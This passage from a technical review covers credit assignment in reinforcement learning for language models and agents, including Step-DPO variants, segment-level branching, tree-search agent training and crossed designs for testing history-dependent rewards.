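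Later versions of Step-DPO changed the judge or the number of steps that receive credit. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Step-DPO* that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first mistake and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a process reward model to score each step and use its scores for the whole solution. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reruns Step-DPO with a process reward model as the judge, and labels steps by sampling completions from each one and checking their final answers.

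*GPO* (2025) proves that step-by-step DPO has the same best policy as training that weights each step by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage over the model's average step after the same prefix. The proof assumes that the model itself wrote the prefix and both next steps, and that preferences follow A. *PAWS* gives whole segments weights of the same form. The weights identify the better step after each prefix, but the average that A subtracts differs from prefix to prefix, so they don't indicate whether a step would be worth as much after a different prefix.

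### Restarting a solution to value its parts

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each segment of a solution changes the chance of a correct answer, without using preferences. At every boundary between segments, the model writes nine new endings. A program checks their final answers, and the share that are correct is the estimated value of the text so far. A segment's credit is the value at its end minus the value at its start. If six of the nine endings written from a segment's start are correct, and three of the nine written from its end, the segment's credit is −0.33, with a standard error of about 0.22.

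One method cuts solutions where the model is unsure. A token is a cutpoint if the model gave it a probability below 0.9, and each segment contains five cutpoints. In one example, a problem about 24 maple trees worth $300 each, the model mistakenly multiplied 600 by $300. The digit 6, where it went wrong, was a cutpoint. Only cutpoints receive credit, because the model was very likely to write the other tokens anyway.

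The comparison method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the final results of several answers to a prompt and gives every token in an answer the same credit. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a model with 1.1 billion parameters reached these scores:

| How the method divides credit | All tokens receive credit | Only cutpoints receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| One credit for the whole answer (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
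| A separate credit for each segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Branching improved the score by 9.3 points when all tokens received credit, but by 3.1 points when only cutpoints did. Much of the 11-point difference between the weakest and strongest methods could therefore be gained without branching.

This version discards the nine endings after checking them. For long solutions, Guo and colleagues instead arrange the continuations in a tree and train on all of them. In their GSM8K test of the tree, the model writes six openings of 30 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 30 tokens, and finishes each of the 36 texts in six ways. Because the 216 solutions share beginnings, the tree would take 9,900 tokens if each solution were 100 tokens long, compared with 21,600 for writing them separately. The value of a text is the average value of its continuations, and a segment's credit is its value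 minus the average value of segments that follow the same prefix.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on harder problems, using 600-token segments and solutions of at most about 4,000 tokens. On a 500-problem test with a limit of 2,000 tokens, it solved 73.6%, against 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of 4,000, the scores were 82.8% and 75.2%, and with a limit of 32,000 they were 84.8% and 84.0%, a difference of four problems. The training seems to have helped the model reach answers in fewer tokens more than it helped with problems it couldn't otherwise solve.

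A tree of this kind contains many prefixes, but it isn't a crossed design because the model writes new endings for each one. A researcher could cross them by copying the same ending after several prefixes. For math this would reveal little, since an ending that uses numbers from one prefix will usually be wrong after another.

### Branching an agent's work

Language models can also work as agents that, in each turn, reason, use a tool such as a search engine, and read what it returns. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) branch between these turns. For each question, the agent first completes a few separate runs, then continues in a new way from each of several turns picked at random. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer.

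Branches halfway through a run cost about half as much as a full run. Two full runs with two branches each therefore cost as much as four full runs but produce six final answers. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that require several searches, the average percentage of correct answers was:

| Training budget per question, in full runs | Separate runs | Branched runs, best tree shape |
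|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

The gain also depended on the model and the task. With a budget of four runs, the score rose from 11.3 to 19.1 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 41.8 to 45.3 for one with 14 billion. On questions that need a single search, the 3-billion-parameter model improved only from 48.1 to 50.0, because runs of about two turns offer few points at which to branch.

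Ji and colleagues give each run two credits, one from comparing it with other runs in its tree and one from comparing it with all runs for the question. With three runs per tree, training collapsed when they used only the comparison within trees. They attribute this to the small number of runs, which makes the average an unreliable baseline. With seven runs per tree, the comparison within trees worked by itself, though combining both gave better results.

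Comparing runs within a tree has another limitation, which adding branches doesn't remove. The credits in a tree add up to zero, so a turn that all its runs share receives almost no net credit, however good or bad it was. The shared prefix's value cancels, as in the broken vase example. Comparing runs across trees restores that value.

They also prove that, when each continuation either succeeds or fails, training on comparisons within a tree pushes the model in the same direction as step-level DPO and differs only in the weight, which is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success from the branch point. The information in a comparison has the same form, so with branching too, the model learns most where the outcome is most uncertain.

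Two methods therefore choose where to branch. *AT²PO* (2026) branches at the turns where the model is most uncertain. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability the model gives the reference answer before and after each turn, and branches from the history before a turn that lowered it. The agent tries several alternative turns there, and the method picks one at random, favoring those that raise the probability most. The agent then finishes the run from the chosen turn, and the original run stays in the tree for comparison.

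Choosing promising alternatives makes the agent's situation look better than it is, so Mukherjee and colleagues weight each branch in inverse proportion to its score. Suppose the alternative turn doubled the probability of the reference answer and succeeded, while the original turn halved it and failed. With credits of +1 and −1, the plain average for the turn before them is 0. The weighted average is −0.6, because the alternative gets a weight of 20% and the original 80%.

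Comparisons by people are less exposed to this problem, because under the Bradley–Terry model the choice probability for a pair doesn't depend on how the designer picked the pair. But if the reward model has no memory, which pairs are selected does affect what it learns, just as the treasure zone's fitted reward depends on how often labelers know that the agent has the key.

On questions that need several searches, the method answered 48.5% correctly with a 4-billion-parameter model and 50.3% with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 47.6% and 48.4% for AT²PO, and training took 9% to 11% longer. Over three training runs, its scores had standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.27 points, so the gains are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Mukherjee and colleagues also varied the parts of the method on one set of questions, using the smaller model:

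| Where the method branches | How it divides credit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that made the answer less likely | TreeHCA | 51.8% |
| Uncertain turns | TreeHCA | 51.2% |
| Uncertain turns | AT²PO | 50.8% |
| Turns that made the answer less likely | AT²PO | 49.6% |
| Random turns | TreeHCA | 49.0% |
| No branching | Same credit for the whole run | 47.5% |

Each row of the table comes from a single training run. On the test for this type of question, the full method's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so most of the ranking could be due to chance.

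CausalFlow, a method for agents, varies earlier events. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), it intervenes on steps to find which ones cause a failure, then builds training pairs of wrong and corrected steps. A crossed design also changes an earlier step, but not to find the cause of a failure.

### Dividing credit without branching

The alternative to running new continuations is to infer credit from labels on complete answers. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on ordinary preferences between whole answers. The model gives a separate reward to each segment of text with a complete meaning, and the segments vary in length. They describe the resulting language models as competitive on three benchmarks of general helpfulness.

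This needs no restarts, and people can label answers as they always have. But as with the steps of a clip, the model has to infer the division from many answers. When a good opening nearly always leads to a good ending, the labels hardly show which one people liked. Branching after the opening would separate the two, because both answers would share that opening.

### When a branch point can be restored

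In most of these experiments, researchers can return an agent to an earlier turn by copying the text up to that point, because searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia doesn't change it. If an agent sends emails or edits files, they must also undo those changes, for example by running the agent on a virtual computer and restoring a copy saved at that turn. Live web searches are also hard to reproduce because the same query may return different pages an hour later.

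A person who resets a real robot by hand will make small errors, which matter in a crossed design if they differ between the prefixes. Suppose treasure is worth 1 per step whether or not the agent has the key, so there is no interaction. If the reset after the key places the robot closer to the treasure, the robot may spend three steps there instead of two. The logits are then 3 and 2, and the difference of 1 looks like an effect of the key. Interleaving the prefixes in random order would prevent a gradual drift in the resets from affecting one prefix more than the other.

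Assmus and colleagues note that some environments don't allow two segments to start from the same state, and designed SP3O not to require it. SP3O uses a weight to correct for changes in the agent's behavior. For each step of a segment, it divides the probability that the current agent would take the recorded action by the probability that the agent in the recording took it, then multiplies these ratios together. If every action has become 20% more likely, a five-step segment has a weight of 2.5 and a 20-step segment has a weight of 38. SP3O limits the ratios to keep training stable. Without limits, an action the current agent would never take makes the weight zero, so the agent learns nothing from recordings of behavior it has abandoned.

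A related problem affects branches that the agent would not produce itself. Lai and colleagues compared preferred steps written by the model with corrections written by GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.8% of the problems after training on its own steps and 55.1% after training on GPT-4's. They explain that a model gives very low probability to text unlike its own, and that training has difficulty raising it. The difference is only 35 problems out of 5,000, but the other methods also let the current model write every continuation.

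For credit assignment, staying close to the agent's own behavior makes sense because the agent needs to learn which of its likely actions are better. Testing for history dependence often requires behavior the agent rarely produces. For example, if an agent always fetches a key, the test needs a prefix in which it doesn't.

The designer should also use fixed continuations after both prefixes instead of letting the agent choose its own actions. An agent that has never approached the treasure without the key may behave erratically when it does. The share of successful endings, which Guo and colleagues use, would then reflect the agent's inexperience as well as the value of the situation.

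### Varying the prefix in dialogue

Conversations would be a good place to test crossed designs because any reply can follow any history. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a dessert recipe ten messages later, and the two replies are a fruit salad and an almond cake. If people choose the fruit salad 95% of the time, they may be thinking of the allergy or may prefer fruit. Comparing the same replies without the allergy message distinguishes these explanations. If people then choose the fruit salad 40% of the time, most now prefer the almond cake, and the logits of the two choice rates differ by 3.35.

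The same four conversations can test a reward model without new labels. Suppose the model scores the fruit salad 1.5 points above the cake when the first message mentions the allergy, and 1.4 points above it when the message doesn't. The model ranks the replies correctly when the allergy is mentioned, but the mention changes the gap by only 0.1, so the model hardly uses the early message. Testing only on conversations that mention the allergy would miss this.

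The designer has to decide what counts as the current state. A language model's input contains the whole conversation, so strictly speaking the two histories end in different states. The test therefore treats the latest message as the current state and checks whether the reward depends on anything before it. The two versions should differ only in the sentence about the allergy, because a change in length or tone could also affect people's choices.

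None of the branching experiments described here asks people to compare the same two continuations after different prefixes, and none tries to recover a known history-dependent reward. Hsiung and colleagues did recover such rewards, but from comparisons made by a program. A first test with people could use the treasure task. Researchers would tell labelers that treasure counts only after a visit to the key zone, show them both continuations after each prefix, and collect about 100 labels per prefix. Running the test with and without the on-screen symbol for the key would show how much of the difference between the logits remains when labelers have to remember the prefix.
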